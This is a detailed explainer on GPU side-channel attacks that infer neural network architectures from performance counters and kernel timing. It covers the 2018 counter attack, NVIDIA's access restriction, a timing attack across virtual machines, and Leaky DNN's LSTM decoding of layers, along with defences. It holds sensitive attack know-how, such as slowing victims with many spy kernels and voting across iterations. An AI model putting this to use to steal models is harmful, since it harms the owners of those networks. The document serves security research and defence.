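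All three classifiers did well, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Some of the standard deviations are large, especially for naive Bayes. Naghibijouybari and colleagues don't state whether these deviations measure variation between the ten rounds of testing or between network sizes. If it is between sizes, the spy may have recognised some sizes almost every time and others much less often.

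They also do not report which sizes the classifiers confused. An attacker could still use an estimate of 2,048 for a network with 4,096 inputs, but not an estimate of 64.

How the researchers selected the top 20 statistics could have raised the scores slightly. If they ranked the statistics on all the traces, the test traces influenced which statistics the classifier used. Ranking the statistics again in each round, on the training traces alone, would avoid this. Neither version of the paper specifies which method they used. The scores in the 2019 version are identical to those of 2018, so it probably describes the original analysis in more detail rather than a new experiment.

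### How many sizes there were

The researchers give the smallest and largest input sizes but not the steps between them. Presumably the sizes doubled each time, from 64 to 128 and so on up to 65,536. That would make 11 sizes and 110 traces, and random guessing would be right 9% of the time. If the sizes instead went up in steps of 64, there would be 1,024 of them, and random guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. A recall of 86% would then be far more impressive.

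The recall scores make it doubtful that there were 11 sizes. With ten traces per size, average recall should equal the share of all traces that a classifier got right, assuming the researchers gave every size equal weight. But no whole number of traces out of 110 gives the random forest's 85.0%, since 93 correct would be 84.5% and 94 would be 85.5%. The smallest number of sizes that fits all three recalls is eight. Out of 80 traces, naive Bayes would have classified 64 correctly, the random forest 68, and the nearest-neighbour method 69. The true number remains uncertain because 16 sizes would also fit, and with hundreds of sizes almost any percentage would.

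If there were eight sizes, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and all three classifiers would still do far better. Their ranking would mean little, however, because the nearest-neighbour method would have beaten the random forest by a single trace, and with only 80 traces the margin of error on its recall would be about 7 or 8 percentage points.

It would also mean that neighbouring sizes were far apart. Going from 64 to 65,536 in seven steps of equal ratio makes each size about 2.7 times the previous one. It is much easier to distinguish 1,000 inputs from 2,700 than from 1,024.

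### One number, with everything else fixed

Naghibijouybari and colleagues recovered one number, the size of the input layer, although they write in their abstract that a spy can "derive the internal parameters of a neural network model". They did not try to recover the number, types or order of the layers. In the nine-layer example above, the input size is not one of the structure's fourteen numbers. It follows from the images, which have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours and so give 3,072 inputs. Anyone who knows what kind of data a network takes may already know the size of its input layer.

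*New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy* (Ober, 2018), a press release from the researchers' university, describes the attack more broadly than the paper does. It gives the number of neurons "in a specific layer of a deep neural network" as an example of what the attack can extract. A deep network has several hidden layers, but the experiment covered only the input layer of a network that probably had a single hidden layer.

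A more serious limitation is that only the input size changed. A larger input layer means more weights, memory traffic and arithmetic, and probably a longer run, so any measurement that grows with the total work would have identified the size. If the number of hidden neurons had also varied, a spy that had learned only to estimate the total work would have confused networks with different input sizes but the same number of weights. For example, a network with 4,096 inputs and 16 hidden neurons has 65,536 weights between these two layers, and so does one with 2,048 inputs and 32 hidden neurons.

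The researchers could have tested this by including pairs of networks with the same number of weights but different input sizes. They could also have trained a classifier on the victim's running time alone, to see how much the counters added. Without either test, the experiment is good evidence that the counters reveal how much work a victim does, but much weaker evidence that they reveal its network's structure.

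The attacker would also need suitable training traces. In the experiment, these came from the same program on the same GPU, so the classifier only had to identify input sizes that were in its training data. A real attacker would have to know or guess the victim's program and its other settings, obtain a copy, and record traces of it at many input sizes on the same model of GPU. This is feasible for a popular library, but for a company's own code it might be harder than finding out the input size some other way.

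The website experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence of how much information the counters carry. Its precision was 93%, whereas random guessing among the 200 sites would be right only 0.5% of the time.

In the 2019 version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the neural network attack a "proof of concept," which is a fairer description of what they had shown. They say they believe the same principles could be extended to arbitrary machine learning models.

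### Whether the two programs ran at the same time

The 2018 paper describes the spy and victim as running concurrently under MPS, but they may not have done so while the spy was reading its counters. NVIDIA's *CUDA Profiler Users Guide*, both in an edition from about the time of the experiment and in a later one, states that collecting events or metrics under MPS causes serialisation, which means that only one of the programs sharing the GPU executes at a time. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling tools and cite the guide, but they do not discuss this.

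The statement concerns NVIDIA's ready-made profilers, and a spy that called CUPTI from its own code might have behaved differently. If the programs did take turns, the scores would still be valid, but the signal would have come mainly from data that the victim had displaced from the caches rather than from competition for arithmetic units. The high ranking of the memory and cache counters is consistent with this. So is the high ranking of the issue stalls, since a warp that misses in the cache has to wait for main memory.

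Turn-taking would also make it less likely that the spy's counts directly included the victim's events, a possibility the previous section left open, because none of the victim's instructions would have executed while a spy kernel was running.

The 2019 version reports that the counters also leak under ordinary time-slicing. Naghibijouybari and colleagues studied machine learning programs that launch several kernels in sequence. They ran many very short spy kernels, each doing some memory operations and some arithmetic, so that the spy and the victim alternated on the GPU. The readings again depended on the parameters of the victim's model. The researchers attribute this to the context switch, which slows the next kernel, and saw the effect mainly in the cache and memory counters.

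They devote one paragraph to this and give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many sizes a time-sliced spy could tell apart. But an attack that doesn't depend on MPS would threaten more systems. Time-slicing also suits attacks on larger networks, which run as a long series of kernels and give the spy many turns between them.

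## 2019: NVIDIA restricts access to the counters

With or without MPS, the 2018 attack relied on ordinary users being able to read the performance counters, which NVIDIA could prevent with a driver update. Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. The company told them it would release a patch letting system administrators deny ordinary users' programs access to the counters.

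The researchers also sent a draft to the security teams at AMD and Intel so that the companies could check their own GPUs. The researchers had attacked only NVIDIA GPUs, but AMD also let programs use performance counters on Linux and Windows.

### How serious the flaw was

NVIDIA (2018) responded on 9 November with a short notice. It rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2018-6260, at 2.2 out of 10 (low) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Ubuntu's security database entry, *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), lists a score of 5.5 (medium). Both scores assume an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine, but they use different ratings for three other factors.

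| Rating | NVIDIA | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | high | low |
| Another user has to do something | yes | no |
| Loss of confidentiality | low | high |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

Most of the gap comes from the confidentiality rating. Changing only that rating in NVIDIA's column raises the CVSS score to 4.4, while changing only the other two raises it to 3.3.

NVIDIA's low rating for confidentiality fits the neural network experiment, which recovered one number about a network that was otherwise fixed. The requirement that another user act is harder to understand, because a spy on a shared server can wait for a training run that the victim was going to start anyway.

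### First a switch, then a new default

NVIDIA released the patched drivers in February 2019. Its *Security Bulletin* (2019) lists version 418.43 for most GPUs on Linux and 419.17 for most on Windows, along with updates to several older series. To close the leak, an administrator had to both install the new driver and turn on the restriction. Ubuntu's changelog for one of these drivers, on Launchpad, likewise describes a new setting "to allow restricting" the counters.

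PC Perspective's *GeForce Driver Updates Contain Security Fixes* (2019) questioned why NVIDIA had left the insecure setting as the default. It also advised readers to worry more about the other seven flaws that the Windows update fixed, which NVIDIA had scored between 6.5 and 8.8.

NVIDIA changed the default soon afterwards. In *Internal error reserving space for ranges*, a thread on its developer forum, a Linux user with driver 418.56 and a system from April 2019 asked why profiling had stopped working. The reply quoted an entry in NVIDIA's changelog about restricting the counters to administrators by default. The Linux default therefore seems to have changed after driver 418.43 and no later than 418.56.

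The Windows change is harder to date. NVIDIA's notes for the third update of its 418 workstation driver mention a new default for the counters but don't specify it. NVIDIA's help page for the setting, *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, says that only administrators have access by default.

Some older drivers did not get the restriction automatically. Ubuntu left several old driver packages unpatched because no updates were available for them. According to NVIDIA's *GRID Software for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes Version 367.134/370.41*, which cover an older series of drivers for virtual machines, administrators of Linux machines still had to turn on the restriction themselves.

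### Who can read the counters in 2026

The restriction is still in force. A user without permission gets an error named ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM, and NVIDIA's help page for this error sets out the current rules:

| System | Who can read the counters by default |
|---|---|
| Linux | root (the administrator account) and users with the CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege; since driver series R565, also users with the narrower CAP_PERFMON privilege |
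| Windows | administrators |
| NVIDIA's car and embedded systems | root, after someone has enabled profiling in the system's configuration |

The page lists Linux drivers from 418.43 and Windows drivers from 419.17 as affected. Those two versions introduced the switch, so the list doesn't show when the default changed.

Until recently, an administrator could either open the counters to everyone or keep them closed to all ordinary users. With driver series R610, NVIDIA added separate permissions on Linux that an administrator can grant to individual users or groups. One permission covers only a program's own context, and another also covers the GPU as a whole. A third allows hardware tracing, which records activity across the GPU. NVIDIA plans to remove the old all-or-nothing setting in a future release.

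A spy with the own-context permission could presumably take the same kind of readings as the 2018 spy, which read only the counters for its own context. The change is still an improvement, because an administrator can now give access to one trusted developer without giving it to everyone else on the machine.

Counters remain readable wherever an administrator has opened them, and administrators have good reason to do so because NVIDIA's profiling tools don't work for ordinary users without counter access. The restriction also affects other companies' tools, and Linaro's *Known issues and limitations* warns users of Linaro's profiler about it. NVIDIA acknowledged that a bug in one 2019 Windows driver for its Tesla GPUs prevented administrators from reopening the counters through the control panel.

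Cloud customers face the same problem. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (2026) explains to customers of the cloud provider Crusoe how to lift the restriction. Lifting it is safe enough on a machine with one user, or with several who trust each other.

The choice is harder on a shared research cluster, where many people need to profile their programs but the operators can't make them all administrators. In *Gpu-metrics-set not found for GH200*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, one participant argued that open access to hardware counters would be "a huge security hole in any kind of shared system". Another objected that requiring administrator rights for all hardware profiling was impractical. Both have a point, and the clusters with the strongest reason to open the counters may also be the ones where a spy could most easily share a GPU with a victim.

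### Virtual machines and partitioned GPUs

Restricting the counters to administrators works less well when customers rent virtual machines, because they are often administrators inside them. This doesn't matter if a virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, since no victim shares the GPU. But NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines share one GPU, so access to the counters has to be restricted from outside the customer's virtual machine.

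The older GRID software made counters available inside a virtual machine only if that machine had the whole GPU. Later vGPU software can support profiling on a shared GPU, but someone has to enable it for each virtual machine through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's *4. Special Configurations*, vGPUs support CUPTI's newer profiling interface but not its older interfaces for events and metrics.

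Profiling may not work even when it is permitted. According to NVIDIA's release notes of April 2026, its CUDA profilers have been unable to collect hardware metrics on vGPUs since release 15.2. NVIDIA lists this as an open issue, so it is probably a bug rather than a security measure. If the company fixes it, protection will again depend on the setting for each virtual machine.

NVIDIA has a more selective rule for Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature that divides one GPU into several smaller ones, called GPU instances. Each has its own SMs and part of the memory. An administrator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have separate SMs but share the GPU instance's memory and memory bandwidth. A program in a compute instance can read counters for its own SMs but not for any unit it shares with another compute instance.

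This rule comes close to separating useful profiling from spying. It still lets a developer count the instructions a kernel executes but stops a spy from counting the misses in a shared cache. It may not stop every leak. If a neighbour's program slows the shared memory, the spy's warps wait longer for data, and the stall counters on the spy's own SMs could reflect this. Issue stalls were among the most informative counters in the 2018 experiment.

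### Less precise readings instead of none

Naghibijouybari and colleagues had instead suggested limiting how often a program could take readings, or making the readings less precise, which would leave ordinary users some access. They considered preventing contention impractical because it would mean giving every program its own GPU or redesigning the hardware.

They tested the idea on another source of information, an interface that reports how much GPU memory is free. A browser reserves and releases memory as it draws a page, so a spy that queries this interface repeatedly can learn to recognise websites. Rounding the answers hides small changes. In this invented example, two pages use memory in different steps, but a spy that sees only multiples of 8 MB cannot tell them apart:

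| Page | Free memory as the page loads (MB) | Rounded down to a multiple of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000, 999, 993, 990 | 1,000, 992, 992, 984 |
| B | 1,000, 995, 993, 987 | 1,000, 992, 992, 984 |

Limiting the spy to two queries per second still left its precision at about 40%. Reporting memory only in steps of 8 MB reduced precision to about 7%, and combining 4 MB steps with a limit on the query rate reduced it to about 4%. That is better than random guessing, so some information still leaked, but too little to identify a site reliably.

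The researchers believed that similar limits would work for performance counters, but they did not test this on counters or on neural networks. The figures may not carry over, because a training run repeats nearly the same work thousands of times, whereas a page loads once per visit. A spy limited to a few readings in each repetition can combine readings from many repetitions.

Suppose each training step takes 0.31 seconds and the spy may measure one very short kernel every half-second. The first reading falls at the start of a step, the second 0.19 seconds into a later one, and the third 0.07 seconds into another. After 31 readings, which take about 15 seconds, the spy has measured the step at 31 points spaced 0.01 seconds apart. Real training steps vary in length, so the spy would have to work out where in the step each reading belonged. Still, a limit of two readings per second would protect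 a training run that lasts for hours much less than it would protect a web page that loads in a few seconds.

Rounding has a similar weakness. If the true counts vary a little between repetitions, some will round up and others down, and the average of many rounded readings can be more precise than any single reading. Rounding in very large steps would make this harder but would also make the counters less useful to developers.

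### Timing instead of counters

NVIDIA's restriction prevents a spy from reading the counters, but contention with the victim's work still slows the spy's kernels, and any program can time its own kernels.

Running time is less informative than a set of counters. Suppose the spy's kernel takes 10 microseconds when it has the GPU to itself and 15 when a victim is also running. The victim could have caused the delay by displacing half of the spy's data from the cache or by keeping the arithmetic units busy. Counters would show many cache misses in the first case and none in the second, but the time alone can't distinguish them. Losing the counters makes the spy's task harder but not impossible. *Veiled Pathways*, a later study, describes GPU side channels that need no administrator rights.

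Researchers had already needed a substitute for the counters in virtual machines. In 2019, Liu, Wei and colleagues presented an attack from one virtual machine on another in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*. They noted that virtual machines typically had no access to the counters, so their spy timed its own kernels.

The experiment used an Intel HD530, a small GPU built into an ordinary desktop processor, and Intel's software for sharing it between virtual machines. The spy ran in one virtual machine and the victim in the other. The spy's kernel read a number from a random place in an array, squared it and wrote it back. A second program launched this kernel repeatedly and recorded how long each run took.

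The victim classified images with one of five well-known trained networks: AlexNet, VGG-16 or one of three versions of GoogLeNet. For each network, Liu and colleagues recorded 1,000 traces of 1,000 timings each. They calculated over 1,200 statistics per trace, including the mean, skew and kurtosis, and kept the 400 most useful. They then trained several classifiers on 80% of the traces and tested them on the rest, about 1,000 traces.

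| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AdaBoost (a weighted combination of simple classifiers) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The two best classifiers identified the network every time, whereas random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In a separate test, the spy distinguished an idle machine from one playing a video or running a game, with an F-measure of 0.95.

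Liu and colleagues call the first result "model extraction", which overstates it. Their spy recognised which of five known networks was running, but did not recover the layers or hyperparameters of any of them. It could not have described a network that was missing from the training traces. An attacker who recognised VGG-16 could look up its structure, but only because the design is already public.

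The five networks also placed very different loads on the GPU. Liu and colleagues observe that the GoogLeNet versions were much more intensive than the other two. They do not say whether the 1,000 traces for each network came from separate runs. If many came from one long run, the test traces would closely resemble the training traces, and the classifiers would have had an easier task than a real attacker.

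It is also unclear how much of the signal came from competition for memory and arithmetic units, the source Liu and colleagues suggest. They report that Intel's software makes virtual machines take turns on the GPU, so a spy kernel may have taken longer partly because it had to wait for the victim's turn to end. This makes little difference to the attacker, since the waiting time also depends on the victim's work.

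Restricting access to the counters would not have stopped this attack, so Liu and colleagues suggest changing how virtual machines share the GPU. They propose capping the resources each machine can use, which would make demanding networks look more like modest ones. They also propose having the hypervisor watch for a machine that keeps launching the same small kernel, and move that machine to a different server.

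## 2020: Recovering layers and hyperparameters from a training run

Liu and colleagues' spy could recognise which of five known networks was running, but to recover an unknown network, an attacker has to work out each layer in turn. In June 2020, Wei, Zhang and colleagues presented such an attack in *Leaky DNN* (deep neural network). Their spy recorded its own performance counters through CUPTI while sharing a GPU with a victim that was training a network. From these traces, the researchers estimated the types and order of the victim's layers, along with hyperparameters such as filter sizes and neuron counts.

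The two programs took turns on the GPU, so the attack did not need MPS. The victims included ZFNet and VGG16, two published image classifiers. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that the attack reconstructed both "with high precision" but gives no percentages.

### What a context switch costs the spy

When the victim's turn ends, the GPU saves the state of any unfinished kernel and loads the spy's. The spy's kernels start with the victim's data in the caches, so they run more slowly until they have fetched their own data again. Wei and colleagues based their whole attack on this effect, which Naghibijouybari and colleagues had described in a paragraph of their 2019 paper.

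*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* mentions that delays and "residual register states" may leak when a GPU switches programs. The attack that the survey describes uses the delays, which reveal only that the victim's work disturbed the spy's. Leftover register contents would be a very different flaw, because they could include the victim's actual data, such as its weights.

The nine-layer network from the beginning gives an idea of what the spy might record. Suppose the network trains on batches of 16 images and the spy gets one turn after each layer. As in the earlier cache example, the L2 cache holds 2 MB, and the spy rereads 1 MB of its own data in 32,768 sectors. These are the spy's misses during the forward phase:

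| Layer | Data the layer uses | Spy's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Convolution | 1.19 MB | 6,198 |
| 2. ReLU | 2.00 MB | 32,768 |
| 3. Max pooling | 1.25 MB | 8,192 |
| 4. Convolution | 0.77 MB | 0 |
| 5. ReLU | 1.00 MB | 0 |
| 6. Max pooling | 0.63 MB | 0 |
| 7. Fully connected | 1.13 MB | 4,352 |
| 8. ReLU | 0.02 MB | 0 |
| 9. Fully connected | 0.01 MB | 0 |

A ReLU layer gives the largest reading, though it has no weights and does almost no arithmetic. Layer 4 performs more multiplications than any other layer but causes no misses. Five of the nine layers give the same reading of zero, so the attacker also needs the length of each layer, the order of the readings, and other counters.

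### Why the researchers attacked training

A trained network answers a request in a fraction of a second, often at a time the attacker can't predict. Training takes much longer and consists of many similar iterations, each of which processes a batch of examples and adjusts the network's weights. With 50,000 images in batches of 16, a single pass through the data takes 3,125 iterations, and training usually takes many passes. Only the weights change between iterations. The layers and their sizes stay the same, so the victim launches nearly the same series of kernels every time.

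Training also gives the spy two chances to observe each layer, one in the forward phase and one in the backward phase. A convolutional or fully connected layer usually needs about twice as many multiplications in the backward phase, because that phase computes both the error for the previous layer and the changes to the layer's own weights. For each image, layer 4 would perform about 1.2 million multiplications in the forward phase and 2.4 million in the backward phase. The extra readings are useful only if the attacker can tell the two phases apart.

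The attack only works if the attacker shares a GPU with the training run. Companies generally train their largest networks on many GPUs at once and have little reason to let other programs slow the training down. An attacker is more likely to get onto the same GPU as a small training run on a shared research machine, where the network's structure may be less valuable. A small network already in service uses only part of a GPU, so its owner has more reason to share it.

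### Slowing the victim to gain readings

The spy takes readings between the victim's turns on the GPU, so a layer may finish before the spy has taken many. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, the attacker therefore runs several lightweight spy kernels at once. This makes the victim's layers take longer to run, so the spy gets more readings per layer.

Suppose every turn lasts 2 milliseconds and a layer needs 6 milliseconds of computing. With one spy program, the layer runs in three turns with two gaps of 2 milliseconds, so it takes 10 milliseconds. With four spy programs, each gap lasts 8 milliseconds and the layer takes 22 milliseconds. If the spies take one reading every 2 milliseconds during the gaps, four spies get eight readings before the layer ends, compared with two for a single spy.

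Those eight readings are less informative than they seem, because the layer still runs in only three turns. The first spy kernel in each gap runs with the cache as the victim left it. By the time the later spy kernels run, the earlier ones have replaced much of the victim's data with their own.

The slowdown is more useful to the spy if it splits the layer into more turns. This can happen because the victim also has to reload its data after each gap, and more spies displace more of that data. If reloading takes a quarter of every turn, the victim does only 1.5 milliseconds of useful work per turn. The layer then needs four turns instead of three, so the spy can observe it at one more point.

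Very short layers remain difficult to tell apart. If a ReLU layer takes 0.1 milliseconds, it may start and finish in the same turn as the layers on either side of it, however long the gaps are. The next reading then covers all of these layers. The spy would do better on a GPU that ended a turn early whenever the victim had no kernel waiting, because some of the switches would then fall between layers.

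### An LSTM reads the trace in order

The 2018 classifiers reduced each trace to a few statistics and lost most of the order of its readings. That order is valuable for identifying a sequence of layers. In the table above, a reading of zero could come from any of five layers, but a zero immediately after a convolution probably comes from ReLU.

Wei and colleagues used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a series one step at a time and retain information from earlier steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Long short-term memory* (1997), and later researchers added the forget gate. At each step t, a standard LSTM calculates the following:

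```
forget gate   f_t = sigmoid(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)
input gate    i_t = sigmoid(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)
output gate   o_t = sigmoid(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)
candidate     g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)

cell state    c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t
output        h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)
```

Here x_t is the list of counter readings at step t, and h_(t-1) is the LSTM's output from the previous step. The LSTM learns the values of W, U and b in training. The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh converts it to a value between -1 and 1. An asterisk means multiplying two lists number by number.

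The cell state is the LSTM's memory. The forget gate determines how much of the old memory remains, the input gate how much of the new candidate is added to it, and the output gate how much of the memory affects the current output. All three gates depend on the readings, so what the LSTM retains can change from one layer to the next.

For example, one number in the cell state might record that a convolution has just run. It starts at 0. When the convolution's reading arrives, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 0.8, so the number becomes 0.8. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the input gate is 0 for the next two readings, the number falls to 0.72 and then to 0.65, which is still a clear record of the convolution when the LSTM reaches the pooling layer. With a forget gate of 0.2, the number would have fallen to 0.03.

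A final calculation turns the output h_t into a probability for each type of layer. To train such an LSTM, an attacker runs networks of known structure next to the spy and labels each reading with the layer that was running. The LSTM also learns from these examples which layers usually follow one another. This helps it classify ambiguous readings, but it can make the LSTM predict a common layer where the victim has an unusual one.

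### From readings to a sequence of layers

Wei and colleagues first divided the trace into iterations. One possible clue to where an iteration ends is the pause while the computer prepares the next batch, when the spy's counts return to the level seen when it runs alone. An attacker who missed such a pause would mistake two iterations for one and conclude that the network had twice as many layers as it has. Comparing segment lengths would help catch this error. If four consecutive segments contain 52, 51, 104 and 52 readings, the third probably covers two iterations.

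Next, an LSTM labels the readings within each iteration. A long layer produces several readings, so the attacker has to merge neighbouring readings that have the same label. This can wrongly join separate layers, particularly in VGG16, whose convolutions come in groups of two or three with only a ReLU between them. If the spy gets no reading during the ReLU, two convolutions merge into one long one.

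The researchers then combined the results from several iterations by voting. In this invented example, the true sequence is convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU, pooling, and a dash marks a layer that the spy missed:

```
iteration 1   conv   ReLU   conv   pool   pool
iteration 2   conv    -     conv   ReLU   pool
iteration 3   conv   ReLU   conv   ReLU   ReLU
iteration 4   conv   ReLU   pool   ReLU   pool
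iteration 5   conv    -     conv   ReLU   pool

majority      conv   ReLU   conv   ReLU   pool
```

Every iteration contains a mistake, but the majority label is correct in every position. The vote works only because the sequences are aligned. If the attacker did not know that a layer was missing from iterations 2 and 5, all later labels in those iterations would shift one place to the left. The third position would then be a tie between convolution and ReLU, and the fourth would wrongly become a pooling layer.

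### How much voting can help

If each of five independent readings of a layer is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is:

```
all five right       0.8^5               = 0.328
exactly four right   5 x 0.8^4 x 0.2     = 0.410
exactly three right  10 x 0.8^3 x 0.2^2  = 0.205
total                                    = 0.942
```

Voting therefore raises the accuracy from 80% to 94%. Nine independent readings would raise it to 98%, and a long training run has thousands of iterations to take readings from.

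However, readings of the same layer are not fully independent, because the victim launches the same kernels in every iteration and so disturbs the spy in much the same way. If a pooling layer in this network resembles the ReLU layers in the training traces, the LSTM is likely to mislabel it every time, and more iterations will make the attacker more confident in the wrong label.

The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose the LSTM always misclassifies 15% of the layers and classifies the others correctly 94% of the time in each iteration. Its overall accuracy is again 80%. A vote among five iterations corrects nearly all the occasional mistakes but none of the constant ones, so the accuracy rises to only 85%, and more iterations cannot raise it above that.

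Voting is most useful against errors that change between iterations. Another program may disturb one iteration but not the next. The context switches also fall at different points in the sequence each time, so the spy may miss a short layer in one iteration and catch it in another. But a majority vote can also remove a real layer, such as a ReLU that the spy catches in only two iterations out of five.

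### Estimating the hyperparameters

Once the attacker has the sequence of layers, they still have to recover the layers' hyperparameters. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes separate LSTMs that estimate neuron counts, filter sizes, the number of filters and strides.

Several hyperparameters affect the same readings, which makes them harder to separate than the layer types. In the earlier table of variations on layer 4, 32 filters with stride 1 and 128 filters with stride 2 need the same number of multiplications. An LSTM that estimates only the stride must use a quantity that does not depend on the number of filters, such as the ratio of the layer's output data to the weights it reads.

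Recovery also depends on which values the LSTM can output. If it chooses among values from its training traces, and these contained only layers with 64, 128, 256 or 512 filters, it cannot identify the 96 filters in ZFNet's first layer and would probably choose 64 or 128. An LSTM that estimates a number directly could return 96, but it could also return 93 or 101, which the attacker would then have to round to a plausible value.

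VGG16 is a weak test of recovering filter size and stride because all 13 of its convolutional layers use 3×3 filters and a stride of 1. A program that ignored the counters and always guessed "3×3, stride 1" would score 100% on both. On ZFNet, the same guess would give the right filter size for only three of the five convolutional layers, because the other two use 7×7 and 5×5 filters. VGG16 is a better test of recovering the number of filters, which varies from 64 to 512 across its layers. The best constant guess would be right for six of the 13.

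### Correcting the sequence by design rules

In the last stage, the attacker corrects the sequence using rules about how people usually design networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* gives the example that convolutional layers typically come before pooling layers. If the decoded sequence starts with a pooling layer and the readings are ambiguous, the attacker can change that layer to a convolution.

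Rules like this describe habits that designers can break. Other rules hold for every network because each layer has to accept the output of the one before it. In the nine-layer network, a stride of 2 in layer 4 would leave layer 7 with 65,536 weights instead of 262,144. If the readings for layer 7 indicate the larger number, an estimate of 2 for layer 4's stride is probably wrong.

Yan and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic in a separate attack that recovers the dimensions of matrix multiplications through a CPU's cache. If a layer has 64 input channels and its filter matrix measures 64×576, each filter has 576 / 64 = 9 weights per channel, so it must be 3×3. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, this reduced the possible structures for VGG16 from 5.4 trillion to 16. Wei and colleagues' spy could not observe matrix dimensions and had only estimates from contention, so the same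 arithmetic would exclude far fewer structures.

Correcting the recovered layers to match common design habits works best on conventional networks like ZFNet and VGG16. It can introduce errors when the victim network has a new design. A network might shrink its images with stride-2 convolutions instead of pooling layers, and an attacker who expected pooling might change some of those convolutions to pooling layers, removing the feature that made the design different. Such errors would matter most to a competitor, who can look up conventional designs without an attack.

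### From single layers to a whole network

An attacker who identifies single layers with high accuracy can still have a low chance of recovering an entire network. VGG16 has 16 layers with weights, 13 convolutional and three fully connected. If an attacker identifies each layer correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 16 right is 0.95^16, or 44%. For ZFNet, which has eight such layers, the chance is 66%.

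| Accuracy per layer | All 8 layers right | All 16 layers right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

The hyperparameters lower the chances further. VGG16 has 42 of them, counting a filter size, a filter count and a stride for each convolutional layer, and a neuron count for each fully connected layer. An attacker who recovered each one with 95% accuracy would get all 42 right only 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy, this would rise to 66%.

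These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors may cluster. An attack that recovers 95% of networks perfectly and gets every layer wrong in the rest could also average 95% per layer. A per-layer average therefore can't replace a count of the networks recovered in full.

The average can also hide weak results for short layers. Suppose a trace has 90 readings from convolutions, five from ReLU layers and five from pooling layers. A decoder that labels every reading as a convolution would be 90% accurate but miss every ReLU and pooling layer. Separate scores for each layer type would show this.

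An imperfect result may still be useful to an attacker. At 95% accuracy per layer, a 16-layer prediction contains 0.8 mistakes on average. The LSTM's probabilities may also show which layers are uncertain. If three layers have two plausible types each, the attacker can train all eight candidate networks to see which performs best, though this takes much more compute for a large network than for a small one. Some mistakes also hardly matter because they are easy to notice. A designer would immediately see that a ReLU layer was missing from VGG16's structure, but a missing convolution would be much harder to spot.

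### Unfamiliar networks and noisy GPUs

The attack is most useful against a network that the attacker has never seen. An LSTM that has learned to label single layers can in principle decode a new combination of them, which Liu and colleagues' classifier could not do. But if the training traces included networks very similar to the victim, the LSTM might partly recognise a familiar sequence instead of decoding the readings. A convincing test would use victims whose combination of layer order and hyperparameter values appeared in no training trace. Published designs such as VGG16 are suitable only if the training set excludes very similar networks.

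The same network can produce very different readings at different batch sizes. In the nine-layer example, layers 1, 2, 3 and 7 caused misses with 16 images per batch, but only layer 7 would with one image per batch. An LSTM trained only on batches of 16 would have no such trace in its training data, so the attacker needs training traces for a range of batch sizes. The GPU model also affects the readings, because a larger cache lets a layer use more data before the spy detects any misses.

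Some compilers also change the sequence of kernels by combining several operations into one kernel. This technique, called operator fusion, saves the time needed to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. If a compiler fuses a convolution with the ReLU after it, the GPU no longer runs a separate ReLU kernel for the spy to detect. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier machine-learning attacks failed on networks optimised in this way. The researchers trained a new model to recognise patterns of fused operations, so fusion makes the attack harder but still possible.

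A third program on the GPU adds noise. If it runs between the victim and the spy, it displaces data from both, and the spy's next reading mainly reflects the third program's work. Voting removes much of this noise if the third program's activity has no fixed relation to the victim's iterations. It works less well if the third program is also training a network with iterations about as long as the victim's, because the same disturbance could then affect the same layers many times in a row.

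### Whether the victim would notice

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* distinguishes passive attacks, which only observe a system, from active ones, which interfere with it to create or increase a leak and often leave detectable traces. *Leaky DNN* is an active attack by this definition because it slows the victim.

If all programs are always busy and get equal turns, one spy doubles the victim's running time and four spies multiply it by five, so a 10-hour training run would take 50 hours. Most training software prints the time per iteration, so the owner could easily notice the slowdown.

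But the attacker does not have to slow the whole run. If an iteration normally takes 0.3 seconds, recording 100 of them at a fifth of the normal speed takes two and a half minutes. A short slowdown is not unusual on a shared GPU, and the victim's owner may be unable to tell which program caused it. The administrator is better placed to find the program and could look for one that repeatedly launches the same tiny kernels, as Liu and colleagues suggested. This rule would also flag some harmless programs, such as a small network answering a steady stream of requests.

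Automatic attack detection exists mainly for CPUs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes systems that monitor a CPU's performance counters and use a classifier to recognise attacks on its caches. Most of this work concerned the theft of encryption keys, and the survey suggests extending it to neural networks.

### Possible defences

NVIDIA restricted access to the counters more than a year before *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* appeared. The paper lists only two conditions for the attack: a GPU shared with the victim, and the ability to run CUDA kernels on it. But the spy collects its traces through CUPTI, so it also needs permission to read the counters. Ordinary users on Linux do not have that permission under the default settings of any driver since spring 2019.

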